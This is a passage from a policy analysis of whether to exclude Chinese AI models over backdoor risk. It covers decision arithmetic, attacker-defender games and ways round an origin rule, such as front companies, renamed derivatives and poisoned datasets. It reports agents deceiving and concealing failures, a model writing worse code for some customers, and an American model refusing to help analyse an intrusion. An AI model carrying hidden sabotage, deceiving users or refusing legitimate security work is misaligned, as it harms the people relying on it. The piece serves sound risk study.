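In the first row, the test would prevent some losses, but not enough to cover its cost and the value of the good models it wrongly rejects. When the possible loss is ten times larger, the test is worth more, but it still lets through 70% of backdoored models, so the buyer does better to reject the model outright. A much better test makes the same model worth adopting.

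The best policy depends on the potential loss and on how often the tests detect sabotage. At a detection power of 30%, accepting is best for losses up to about $250m, assessing from there to about $607m, and excluding above that. At 90%, assessing is best from about $84m to $4.2bn. Below roughly 15%, assessing is never best, and the best policy switches directly from accepting to excluding once the potential loss passes $500m. An origin rule therefore does best where the potential loss is very large and the saboteur is good enough to defeat the tests. Those conditions fit a state attacking a defence ministry much better than they fit a careless outsider doctoring a model that hotels use.

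Whether to exclude a model depends as much on its value as on the danger. If V in the second row were $2m instead of $0.5m, accepting would be worth $1m and assessing about $1.15m, so exclusion would be the worst of the three choices. Buyers can also reduce L by limiting what the model can access, which may cost less than a better test or a worse model.

### When the substitute also carries a risk

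The calculation so far gives exclusion an unfair advantage, because no substitute is perfectly safe. Let q be the probability that the substitute hides a harmful behaviour relevant to the same user, and assume that the loss would be the same. Excluding the first model now has an expected payoff of −qL, and accepting it is better than excluding it whenever

V > (p − q)L.

The case for exclusion depends on the difference between the two risks, p and q. If they are equal, no loss is large enough to justify exclusion, because the buyer would face the same risk with a model it likes less.

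Exclusion was clearly the best choice in the second row of the table. But if q is 0.0005, half of p, excluding and accepting both have an expected payoff of −$0.5m, while assessing has the best, at about −$0.3m. With these figures, exclusion is the best choice only if q is below about 0.00029, so the substitute has to be at least three and a half times less likely than the excluded model to contain a backdoor.

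Much of the public argument about Chinese models considers only p. A finding that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor gives no reason to prefer an American one until someone compares the two. Risks that affect both, such as poisoned public code, largely cancel out. Gradient Flow argues that Qwen and DeepSeek pose the same technical security challenges as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. If so, p − q comes almost entirely from what governments can make developers do.

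*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* goes further and treats national origin as no evidence of a backdoor at all. That assumption is sensible for finding controls that work whoever the attacker is, but it doesn't establish that p and q are equal. The paper observes that the original developer has unusually broad power to plant a backdoor, because it controls the training, the evaluation and the records, so it matters which government can command that developer. But a state can also attack the substitute. In the scenario that opens *AI Integrity*, Chinese intelligence operatives poison the training data of an American coding agent.

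A substitute can fail in ways unrelated to backdoors, and those failures affect V. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked an American closed model to analyse the intrusion. The model refused because its safeguards mistook the requests for hacking, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Hugging Face instead used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) took the episode as a warning against judging security value by national origin. That warning is sound for V, but one successful use of GLM-5.2 doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor that did not activate.

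### One decision for many buyers

A government has to consider thousands of buyers at once. Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content the authorities settle before people act, from standards, whose content they settle afterwards. "No Chinese models on defence networks" is a rule, and "use only reasonably safe models" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the resources each requires. A rule usually takes more work to write, because someone has to investigate the question first, but it is easier to follow because people don't each have to work out what it requires. The more often the same question arises, the more worthwhile it is to answer it once.

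That seems to favour a central decision, though not necessarily one based on origin. If 10,000 companies each spent $50,000 assessing Chinese models, they would spend $500m, much of it on examining the same weights. Kaplow treats a law's simplicity as separate from its timing, and a government could also decide in advance with a detailed rule, such as a list of permitted models. At the same price per test, examining all 857 models once would cost about $43m, so most of the saving doesn't depend on deciding by country.

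An origin rule is cheaper still but leads to more mistakes. It excludes sound Chinese models and lets in risky ones from elsewhere, including undisclosed derivatives. Suppose a fifth of Chinese models come from developers with close military ties and have a p of 0.45%, while the rest have a p of 0.0125%, so the average is still 0.1%. If L is $1bn and the substitute is safe, excluding all Chinese models gives up an expected $375,000 on each of the less risky ones. Checking every developer's ownership and contracts would be worth up to $300,000 per model. The gain from checking is smaller if those ties are hard to verify or make little difference to the risk.

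Just Security proposes testing all sufficiently capable models, whatever their origin, for cyber and biological dangers and for escape from human control, and allowing those that pass into the American market. The article concedes that a pass would not guarantee safety, but expects it to make the risk manageable. That may be true of dangerous abilities, which testers can measure, but it is much less likely to be true of hidden behaviour, which tests may have almost no power to detect. The article's principle that a regime good enough for American models should be good enough for Chinese ones also assumes that p and q are similar, since the same test leaves different risks if they differ.

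Regulators could also base rules on how a model is used. According to Shopifreaks, Hussein Abbass, who teaches AI at the University of New South Wales, suggested that countries classify models much as they classify films. A regulator could then allow a model for translation but forbid it in a power station's control room. Such ratings would suit risks that depend mainly on L, but the regulator would still have to decide how much weight to give the developer's country.

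The government has a reason to intervene even when each buyer has correctly calculated its own risk, because a company counts only its own losses and cannot lose more than it owns. If a backdoor in a popular model struck a thousand companies on the same day, hospitals might lose their suppliers and banks their payment systems, and many of the victims would never have chosen the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* calls this correlated exposure and adds that the attack may also reach backups if the same agents or passwords control them.

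Correlation raises the expected loss only if failing together causes extra damage. Without it, a thousand companies that each face a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100m have the same expected loss whether they fail separately or together. In the first row of the table, each company gained an expected $0.4m by accepting the model. For a thousand such companies, with the substitute assumed safe, the extra damage would have to exceed $400bn to make their combined choice a bad one at that p. Damage on that scale is conceivable if the model writes software for much of the economy, but not if a thousand hotels use it to answer guests' questions.

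The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China cite a smaller precedent. American telephone companies, mostly small rural ones, bought equipment from Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5bn programme to remove it. That money paid for removal, not for damage by saboteurs, so the case supports a different argument, that a government which expects to restrict a technology should do so before it is widely installed. The committees expect renamed derivatives of AI models to be harder to find than network radios.

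Their recommendations fit the arithmetic better than a general ban would. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they would prohibit Chinese models in government systems and federal contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. In many of those uses, L is large and much of the loss would fall on the public. But federal contract work also includes many jobs in which a hidden flaw would do little damage.

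### Deciding without a reliable p

Sceptics can raise the serious objection that this calculation gives false precision to a guess. The chain produces anything from one in 100,000 to several in a hundred, depending on who fills it in, and the historical record allows almost any figure in between. With L in the billions, an official who wants a ban can find a p that justifies it, and a lobbyist who opposes one can find a p that doesn't. Banerjee and Aarne, who have studied the attackers closely, describe their likelihood in words rather than as a percentage.

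A buyer with a safe substitute does not need to know p exactly, only whether it exceeds V/L, the threshold above which excluding the model is better than accepting it. For a bakery that saves $5,000 and could lose $20,000, the threshold is 25%, and hardly anyone believes that a quarter of Chinese models contain a backdoor aimed at bakeries. For a defence network with $0.5m to gain and $50bn to lose, it is one in 100,000, and few people would confidently put p below that. If the substitute has its own risk, q, the same threshold applies to p − q. This method works when p is clearly above or below the threshold, but a company with $0.5m to gain and $500m to lose has a threshold of 0.1%, in the middle of the range that people dispute. L may also be as hard to estimate as p, in which case the method can replace a guess about p with a guess about L.

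Analysts can also try a range of values. If p lies anywhere between 0.001% and 1%, and the company in the table could lose only $10m, accepting is always best and the dispute about p does not matter. With $1bn at stake, accepting has an expected payoff of $0.49m at the bottom of the range and −$9.5m at the top, so the range does not settle the choice. Someone who must decide anyway can use an average value of p, since all three payoffs change in proportion to p. But extreme views dominate such averages. If a buyer thinks there is a 90% chance that p is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 1%, the average is about 0.11%, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the pessimistic figure. The decision then depends on how much weight to give the pessimists, and there is little evidence about that either.

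The precautionary argument avoids the calculation by holding that when a harm could be catastrophic or irreversible, the authorities should act without waiting for proof that it is likely. There is some sense in this, because a ministry can switch to another model next year but cannot recover a weapon design that a foreign service has already copied. But the worst case for the substitute may be just as bad, in which case a rule based only on worst cases would exclude both. No developer, Chinese or American, can prove that its model has no backdoor, so a ministry that demanded such proof from everyone would have no model to use. To exclude only the Chinese models, the ministry still has to believe that p is higher than q, and it should be able to explain why.

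## How an adversary responds to an origin rule

The probability that a Chinese model hides a backdoor, p, and the same probability for its substitute, q, may change once a government acts on them. A state that wants to reach a defence ministry's network can read the ministry's purchasing rules and look for another way in. Suppose p is 0.1% and q is 0.05%, and a ban on Chinese models leads that state to try harder to sabotage American ones, raising q to 0.08%. The ministry expected the ban to reduce its risk by 0.05 percentage points, but the reduction is only 0.02.

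This effect matters for a rule that covers many valuable targets at once, such as a government-wide ban. A hotel chain can ignore it, because no intelligence service will change its plans over one chain's choice of model.

### A game with two routes

Suppose an attacker can work through either a foreign model or a domestic pipeline (the data, tools and staff a domestic developer relies on). The defender can check only one of these routes, and an attack through the checked route gains the attacker nothing. An attack through the unchecked route gains the attacker 8 if it is the foreign model and 3 if it is the domestic pipeline; both figures are invented. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

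Past attack frequencies can mislead a defender when the attacker chooses the route. Suppose 90% of past attacks came through foreign models. If future attacks were split at random in the same proportions, a defender who always checked foreign models would lose 3 in 10% of cases, or 0.3 on average. But an attacker who knows the policy will always use the domestic pipeline and gain 3, ten times the average loss estimated from past attacks.

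The defender does better by choosing at random which route to check. If it checks the foreign route with probability x, a foreign attack is worth 8(1 − x) to the attacker on average, and a domestic attack is worth 3x. These are equal when x is 8/11, or about 73%, and the attacker then gets an average of 24/11, or about 2.2, from either route.

| How often the defender checks the foreign route | Value of a foreign attack | Value of a domestic attack | Attacker's best result |
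|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Half the time | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 8/11 of the time | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Always | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The attacker's best mixture is to use the foreign route 3/11 of the time and the domestic route 8/11 of the time. Most attacks come through the domestic route, even though it is less valuable, because the defender checks it less often. An official who counted those attacks and moved every check to the domestic route would leave the foreign route, which is worth 8 to the attacker, unchecked.

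Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found a similar contrast in how best to divide a limited budget among sites that need protection. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money where it has the most effect, whereas the best policy against an opponent is to spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites.

Some attackers adapt to the defender's policy and others do not. *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) models this mixture. In the two-route game, suppose that attackers who ignore the policy use foreign models 90% of the time. Always checking foreign models is then the best policy unless more than about 70% of attackers adapt. How often past attackers used foreign models is still relevant, but less so the more capable the likely attacker is.

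### Where AI procurement departs from the game

The game assumes that the attacker knows how often the defender checks each route but not which one it will check next. An airport can keep its next check unpredictable by searching different passengers every day. A ministry cannot sensibly ban Chinese models on eight days out of eleven, so a standing ban corresponds to the bottom row of the table. Governments could instead draw lots each month to decide which models, datasets and suppliers their testers examine.

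The game also assumes that a check always catches an attack. If a check caught only 30% of attacks, the foreign route would still be worth 5.6 to the attacker even if the defender always checked it. That is more than an unchecked domestic route is worth, so the defender would have no reason to divide its checks between the two. Randomising helps the defender only when a check catches more than five-eighths of attacks, and current tests may catch a far smaller share of the backdoors that a well-prepared state plants.

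Unlike a check, a ban keeps a model out whether or not anyone can find the backdoor. It also takes little of the testers' time, so the defender can ban foreign models and spend its whole testing budget on the domestic pipeline. Even with tests that catch only 30% of attacks, this would leave the attacker with a payoff of 2.1, slightly less than under the best mixture of perfect checks. That is a real argument for an origin rule, although the game leaves out what the buyer gives up by losing the foreign models.

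Timing also favours the defender. An attacker who publishes weights with a backdoor cannot recall them, and testers can examine the same file years later with better methods. The risk of later discovery should deter a cautious state more than the game suggests. This deterrent is weaker for a hosted service, where the developer can quickly replace the model.

### Probing a known profile

American airports once used a system called CAPS to choose passengers for extra searches. Its profile was secret, but passengers could see whether the system had picked them. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) pointed out in *Carnival Booth* that a terrorist group could send its members on harmless flights, find one whom CAPS consistently ignored, and use that person for the attack.

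They compared CAPS with random selection at an airport that can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. They assumed that a thorough search catches 75% of attackers and an ordinary one 25%. With random selection, the airport catches

0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29%.

In their example, CAPS picks 6% of passengers by profile and 2% at random. Once the group has found someone whom the profile never picks, the airport catches

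0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 26%.

That is three points worse than random selection, though the paper says four. In the paper's simulations, CAPS was already worse than random selection if the group waited for four trips in a row without a flag. But by the same formula, a profile that picked half of all terrorists would catch 51% of them if nobody probed it, so the profile is still valuable against careless attackers.

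Martonosi and Barnett (2006) replied in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* that probing can also discourage an attack. In their example, a lone terrorist will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. The system has a 60% chance of picking him for a thorough search. He would get through a thorough search 15% of the time and an ordinary search 80% of the time. If he does not probe, his overall chance of success is 41%, so he attacks. If he takes a trial flight first, he gives up in the 60% of cases where the system picks him, because his chance would then be only 15%. He attacks in the other 40% of cases and succeeds in 80% of those, which makes his overall chance 32%. Martonosi and Barnett also doubted that terrorist groups have an endless supply of members whom the system would rate independently.

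Governments and companies usually publish their origin rules, so a saboteur would probe enforcement instead, perhaps by offering a model through an intermediary in a third country to see whether agencies accept it. This costs far more than buying a plane ticket to test airport screening, because the intermediary needs a model good enough to sell. That expense, and the risk that a rejection would expose the arrangement, could make deterrence stronger than at an airport.

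Of these findings, the benefit of improving ordinary searches applies best to AI. When Chakrabarti and Strauss raised the success rate of ordinary searches from 25% to 40%, the random system caught 42.8% of attackers. That change was much larger than the three-point difference between CAPS and random selection. Martonosi and Barnett likewise found that better screening for everyone might help more than a better profile. For AI, the nearest equivalent to better ordinary searches is a limit on what any model can read, change or send, which works regardless of who planted the backdoor.

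### How often to check the riskier group

Even when nobody adapts to a profile, checking people in proportion to their risk can waste effort. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, considers one offender hidden in a large population, with accurate estimates of everyone's risk. Officers pick people at random and may pick the same person twice. Let rᵢ be the probability that person i is the offender and sᵢ the probability that a given check picks that person. If person i is the offender, officers need 1/sᵢ checks on average to find them, so the expected number of checks is

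Σ rᵢ/sᵢ.

If officers check everyone equally, each sᵢ is 1/N in a population of N, and the sum is N. If they check in proportion to risk, sᵢ equals rᵢ, every term is 1, and the sum is again N. Profiling this way is no better than checking everyone equally, because officers keep searching the same innocent high-risk people. The sum is smallest when sᵢ is proportional to the square root of rᵢ. Pacific Standard's *Hey TSA, Racial Profiling Doesn’t Work* quotes Press's example that someone nine times as likely to be the offender should face only three times as many checks.

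In a group of 1,000 people where 100 are each nine times as risky as the rest, equal and proportional checking both need 1,000 checks on average, while the square-root rule needs 800. But officers who could list everyone and check each person once, starting with the riskiest, would need only about 300. Press acknowledges that this method is better where possible.

A testing agency can record which model files it has examined, so Press's argument against strong profiling does not apply to a one-time audit of published weights. In such an audit, the agency should begin with the models it considers most suspect. The argument is stronger for hosted services, which can change, and frequently updated software packages, if inspectors sample them repeatedly.

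Press also shows that when a check can miss the offender, the square-root rule comes closer to the best possible method, because even the best method must then repeat checks. But he assumes that each repeated check has an independent chance of success, which is not true of tests that all omit a backdoor's trigger.

### How groups respond to profiling

Harcourt (2006), in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, asked whether police searches aimed at young Muslim men would reduce terrorism. He accepted that such searches would at first detect more attacks if the profiled group offends more often. But people outside the profile then face less risk of a search and may offend more, as accountants might cheat more on their taxes if inspectors concentrated on car dealers. Terrorist organisations can also recruit outside the profile.

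The result depends on how strongly each group responds to policing, which economists call its elasticity. If the profiled group responds less than everyone else, offending can rise more outside the group than it falls inside it. In one of Harcourt's hypothetical examples, profiling raises the overall rate from 1.15 to 1.3 offences per 100 million people. Group size also matters, because a small change in the behaviour of a majority can outweigh a larger change in a minority, as Shalizi notes in a review of Harcourt's book *Against Prediction*.

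Economists have disputed this reasoning. *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008) argues that profiling is always efficient when the authorities implement it properly. Moskos, who also reviewed Harcourt's book, found the argument intriguing but more convincing in theory than in practice. Harcourt found no empirical study of racial profiling against terrorism and said its effect was unknown.

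Harcourt had better evidence that attackers change their methods. After American airports introduced compulsory screening in 1973, hijackings fell sharply, and the economist William Landes estimated that 41 to 67 fewer took place on flights leaving the United States. Later studies that Harcourt cites found a proportionally larger increase in other kinds of attack, including assassinations and hostage-taking. Stronger defences at American embassies had a similar effect.

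Harcourt's mechanism applies only partly to AI. It depends on a fixed number of police, so that searching one group more means searching the other less. A ban on Chinese models needs few inspectors and does not by itself make American ones easier to sabotage, though it would if agencies responded by testing everything else less. Harcourt's groups also consist of many people who decide separately, whereas the fear about Chinese models concerns one government that can choose among several routes. The outcome then depends on how good that government's next-best route is.

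### Ways round an origin rule

The most direct way for a state to evade an origin rule is through a front company that it controls but registers in another country. The company has full control over training, so it could plant a backdoor as easily as a company in China could. But it needs engineers, computing power and a model that people want, and investigators can trace its owners and money. It can easily evade a rule based only on place of registration. Basing the rule on who controls the company and where its engineers work makes evasion harder, but the rule then takes more work to apply.

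A derivative with a new name needs much less preparation. Sometimes the saboteur does not have to arrange it, because ordinary companies adapt Chinese weights for their own reasons, as Cursor's maker did with Kimi. The saboteur loses some control, because the later training might weaken the backdoor and the adapting company chooses its own customers. If this route is worth 6 to the attacker in the game above, banning only the original model lowers the attacker's best result from 8 to 6. Banning derivatives as well lowers it to 3, if buyers can identify them.

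A saboteur can use shared datasets and software tools to reach models that are not derived from Chinese ones. Contributors can be anonymous, and experiments on data poisoning suggest that a small number of doctored documents can be enough. The attack succeeds only if the intended developer collects the material, its filters miss it and the resulting behaviour is useful to the saboteur. Poisoned public data may also end up in models that the saboteur's own country uses. An origin rule for models does not block this route, and a rule based on contributors' nationality would be hard to enforce because many contributors give only a username.

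A state can also give up on models and return to stolen passwords and deceptive emails. If those methods already give it most of what it wants from a ministry, excluding Chinese models will do little to protect the ministry.

### When closing one route still helps

Defenders of an origin rule can answer that the attacker loses something by switching to any alternative. In the two-route game, closing the foreign route cuts the attacker's best result from 8 to 3, while the best random policy cuts it only a further 0.8. If preparing the domestic attack reduced the attacker's result by more than 3, the attacker would give up altogether. Harcourt quotes a similar point from the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, that partial measures may help by pushing terrorists towards less harmful attacks.

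This reply is strongest where the blocked route could do exceptional damage. Schneier argues in *Airport Passenger Screening* that aeroplanes deserve some extra protection because even a small explosion can kill everyone on board, but adds that little has improved if terrorists simply move to shopping malls. Banning a Chinese model from writing code for a weapons network might similarly be justified even if the saboteur would try something else. The saboteur would have to recruit an insider or build a convincing front company, and both take time and risk discovery.

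The reply is much weaker if the rule leaves a close equivalent available, as when a ministry bans Qwen but accepts a derivative without asking which model it was built from. It also weakens over time. Harcourt observes that rare attacks give the attacker long intervals in which to adjust, and a state planning for a war several years away could use that time to build a front company's reputation.

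It can fail completely if the attacker's gain and the defender's loss differ, though the game assumes they are equal. A poisoned public dataset might give an intelligence service little of the information it wanted from one ministry, but leave flaws in software that thousands of other organisations use. Suppose the service gains 3 from this attack and the public loses 10. A ban that pushed the service to this attack from one in which the service gains 8 and the public loses 8 would leave the public worse off.

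## What developers and researchers lose by excluding Chinese models

The case for exclusion weakens as V, a Chinese model's advantage over its substitute, grows. V depends on what each buyer would use instead. A company willing to send its data to an American developer can get a more capable model than any Chinese one, though often at a higher price. A company that wants to hold the weights itself will find weaker alternatives to the largest Chinese models, but at least one close match for the small ones. Researchers can usually find another model to study, but they cannot transfer their completed experiments to it.

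### How far Chinese models trail

When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 had matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have practised on. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 97% and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek solved half the time.

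The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2, which came out in June. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, and about as capable on cyber tasks as one from February 2026. NIST estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was around four months behind on cyber tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

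Model rankings change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third on the research firm Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At the start of September, the best open model was three points behind the leader, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, which accounts for some of the apparent widening. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

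A buyer that can use a closed American model therefore loses no general capability by excluding Chinese ones. However, it may pay more, and it may lose the freedom to modify the model and the assurance that nobody can switch the model off.

### Substitutes with open weights

A buyer that wants the weights has weaker alternatives outside China. The House committees found that the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab all publish open models, but Uren considers them worse than the Chinese ones. The leading European candidate is France's Mistral. In July, the National Law Review described its flagship as a strong open-weight model but not a frontier one. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and Singapore's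 SEA-LION both build on China's Qwen, so a rule that covered derivatives would exclude them too.

The ranking matters less to buyers with modest hardware, because the best open models are too large for them to run. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists at least 64 AI chips for serving it. Mozilla found in September that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

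Among smaller models, an American company has caught up on at least one measure. In late November, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B. Tom's Hardware noted that the Qwen model was several months old and that Google had not released a new series of its open Gemma models since April. Models with the same average score can still differ on particular tasks, so a company that summarises Korean legal documents would have to test both. But a buyer choosing between the two might lose almost nothing by taking the American one, whereas a month earlier the American options would have been worse.

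Chinese developers do not have a clear advantage in licences. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. Inkling-Small, an earlier model from the American company Thinking Machines, has a similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Some Chinese terms are also becoming stricter. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee on China wrote that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only as a hosted service. A company that has an older MIT-licensed model can keep using it, but the next version may not come on the same terms.

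### The thirtyfold price difference

The committees also reported that American models can cost up to 30 times more than Chinese ones per token (a word or word fragment, the unit by which developers charge). As Uren points out, this figure compares the prices of hosted services, and the committees did not work out what it costs a company to run the weights itself. The figure is also the maximum difference, not a typical one.

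Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of finished work, because models use different numbers of tokens and fail at different rates. Suppose an attempt costs 1 cent with a cheap model and 30 cents with an expensive one, and they fail 10% and 5% of the time. If each failure takes $10 of an engineer's time to fix, the average cost per task is $1.01 with the cheap model and $0.80 with the expensive one. If each failure costs 50 cents to fix, the averages are 6 cents and about 33 cents. The cheap model is therefore the better buy for routine summaries, where mistakes cost little to fix, but not for code that engineers have to repair.

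CAISI made a comparison closer to the choice a buyer would face under an origin rule. It looked for an American model that was similar in ability to DeepSeek V4 Pro and did not cost much more per token, and found OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. These were the developers' prices per million tokens.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input held in memory | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
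| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven sets of tasks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so these figures leave out the cost of failures, but the differences are far smaller than a factor of 30. A buyer that switched from DeepSeek to GPT-5.4 mini might pay up to about twice as much, or might save money.

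Which model costs less also depends on the type of work. Suppose a company summarises 250,000 support cases a day, each with 3,000 tokens of new input and 200 of output. At the listed prices, it would pay about $540,000 a year for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $290,000 for GPT-5.4 mini, assuming both models split text into tokens the same way and add no hidden reasoning. The American model costs less here because summarising uses far more input than output, and its price for new input is lower.

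Other comparisons show larger savings. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's report cites a test of computer tasks in which GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 at less than a fifth of the cost per test. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, but another organisation, vals.ai, produced the test results. In The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025), the South Korean company Univa credits Qwen with helping to cut its costs by 30%. That saving is smaller than list prices suggest, perhaps because the model is only one of a company's expenses.

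A company that runs a model itself pays for hardware instead of paying per token. If it rented 64 chips for Kimi K3 at an assumed $3 an hour each, it would pay about $1.7m a year whether the chips were busy or idle. That could be cheap for a company with millions of customers but far too expensive for a law firm with 50 staff. The law firm could instead buy access from an American host, which spreads the hardware cost over many customers and keeps the data out of China.

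### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The House committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April 2026 and to DoorDash, the food delivery company, in July. In their letter to DoorDash, which the House Homeland Security Committee quoted, the chairmen accepted that companies may choose Chinese models for their ability, cost and flexibility, and to avoid depending on a few suppliers. The three companies gave similar reasons.

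Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Qwen "fast and cheap". Airbnb told the House committees that closed models offered it only limited flexibility. If it switched, Airbnb would have to customise another model and check its answers, but it would still have the support records it needs for both tasks. Airbnb has said that the vast majority of its AI activity relies on American models, so it already has other suppliers.

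DoorDash told the committees that it had put 25 families of Chinese models into real use, meaning it had spent at least $5,000 running each. That count is a poor measure of dependence, since 25 families at the minimum would total only $125,000 of computing. DoorDash's answer about switching is more useful. Constantin reports that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, while most other uses could switch almost immediately. For those other uses, a developer that excludes Chinese models mainly loses any advantage they offer in price or quality.

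Anysphere would have more to redo, because it built Composer 2, its main programming model, by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code. It cannot simply copy the results of that training into a different base model. Even so, it told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". It has announced no decision or timetable.

Anysphere's plan is weak evidence that Kimi is unsafe. "Geopolitical risk" could as easily mean a fear of sanctions or lost government customers as a fear of backdoors. Anysphere also has an unusually good substitute. SpaceX, which bought it in August, develops the Grok models, and Cursor has helped to train them, according to Mint. An independent start-up would have to find another base model or pay to train one.

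Three companies are too few to show what a ban would cost the whole economy, and the committees called the cases illustrative. The companies were answering legislators who disapproved of their choices, so they had a reason to describe their use as limited and easy to change, but a company that feared a ban also had a reason to stress how long switching would take. Records of past migrations, with the hours of work and the change in error rates, would be better evidence than the companies' own estimates.

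### Research on Chinese models

Researchers often care more about having the same model as their colleagues than about having the best one. If a team in Singapore reports that a group of features inside Qwen controls deception, a team in Boston needs the same Qwen weights to check the finding. Repeating the experiment on Google's Gemma would test whether the result holds for other models, but a failure there would not show that the Singapore team had made a mistake.

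Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, depends especially on open weights. A hosted service usually gives outsiders only the model's answers, and its owner can change or withdraw the model before anyone repeats the work. American open models allow the same kind of research, so a new project could often start with one of them, but an existing project built on a Chinese model would lose its points of comparison.

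Developers of all kinds commonly build on Qwen. By November 2025, Alibaba counted more than 170,000 models based on it, according to The Wire China. The committees put Chinese models' share of downloads from the leading public library at 41% over the preceding year. A safety researcher who avoided Chinese models would therefore be ignoring many of the systems that people use. The figures combine researchers with companies and hobbyists, so they do not measure how much published research depends on Chinese models.

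Exclusion would also make it harder to study the risks that motivate it. CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1's weights and found that the model wrote worse code for some customers, and other researchers looked inside Qwen2.5-7B and found traces of its censorship training. The Straits Times reports that Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting problems such as deception and concealed failures in agents built on Chinese models. Without the weights, American researchers would have to send their questions to the developers' hosted services or rely on results from abroad that they could not check.

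CAISI's testers downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on their own cloud servers, then reproduced some of the developer's reported scores to check they had set the model up correctly. They noted that the developer's hosted service might have given different results, especially on security. A ban on federal use without an exemption for testing would prevent this work.

Some research questions need a particular pair of models. Z.ai states in *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, that all the improvement came from later training, and that cyber ability grew faster than the company expected. If that is right, a researcher with both sets of weights can examine how later training produced a dangerous ability, but could not substitute an American model for either one.

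The potential loss, L, is also small in most research. A model on an isolated machine with no passwords or private data can steal little and sabotage only the experiment. If changing models would cost a laboratory $50,000 in repeated work, and a backdoor could cost it $100,000, exclusion makes sense only if the Chinese model is at least 50 percentage points more likely than the substitute to contain a relevant backdoor. The calculation changes if the laboratory uses the model to write code for a hospital or generate training data for a product, because a flaw could then affect people outside the laboratory.

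Excluding Chinese models might benefit science by pushing researchers to study other models, since a result found only in Qwen may be a peculiarity of Qwen. But a journal or funder could get the same benefit without excluding Qwen by asking for a second model in each study.

### Whether leaving later costs more

Supporters of early exclusion can accept these losses and still argue that excluding Chinese models later would make them larger. The committees cite the costly removal of Huawei's telephone equipment. They also cite the Chinese drone maker DJI, whose products had become standard among police forces, farmers and power companies before the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

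The argument is sound where a restriction is likely and leaving would be expensive. Suppose a Chinese model saves a company $200,000 a year, and a forced exit in three years would cost $1m more than switching now. Waiting would save the company $600,000, so it is worthwhile unless the chance of a forced exit is above 60%. If the extra cost were $3m, the threshold would be 20%. A defence contractor might reasonably expect a restriction and switch now, while a hotel chain might reasonably wait.

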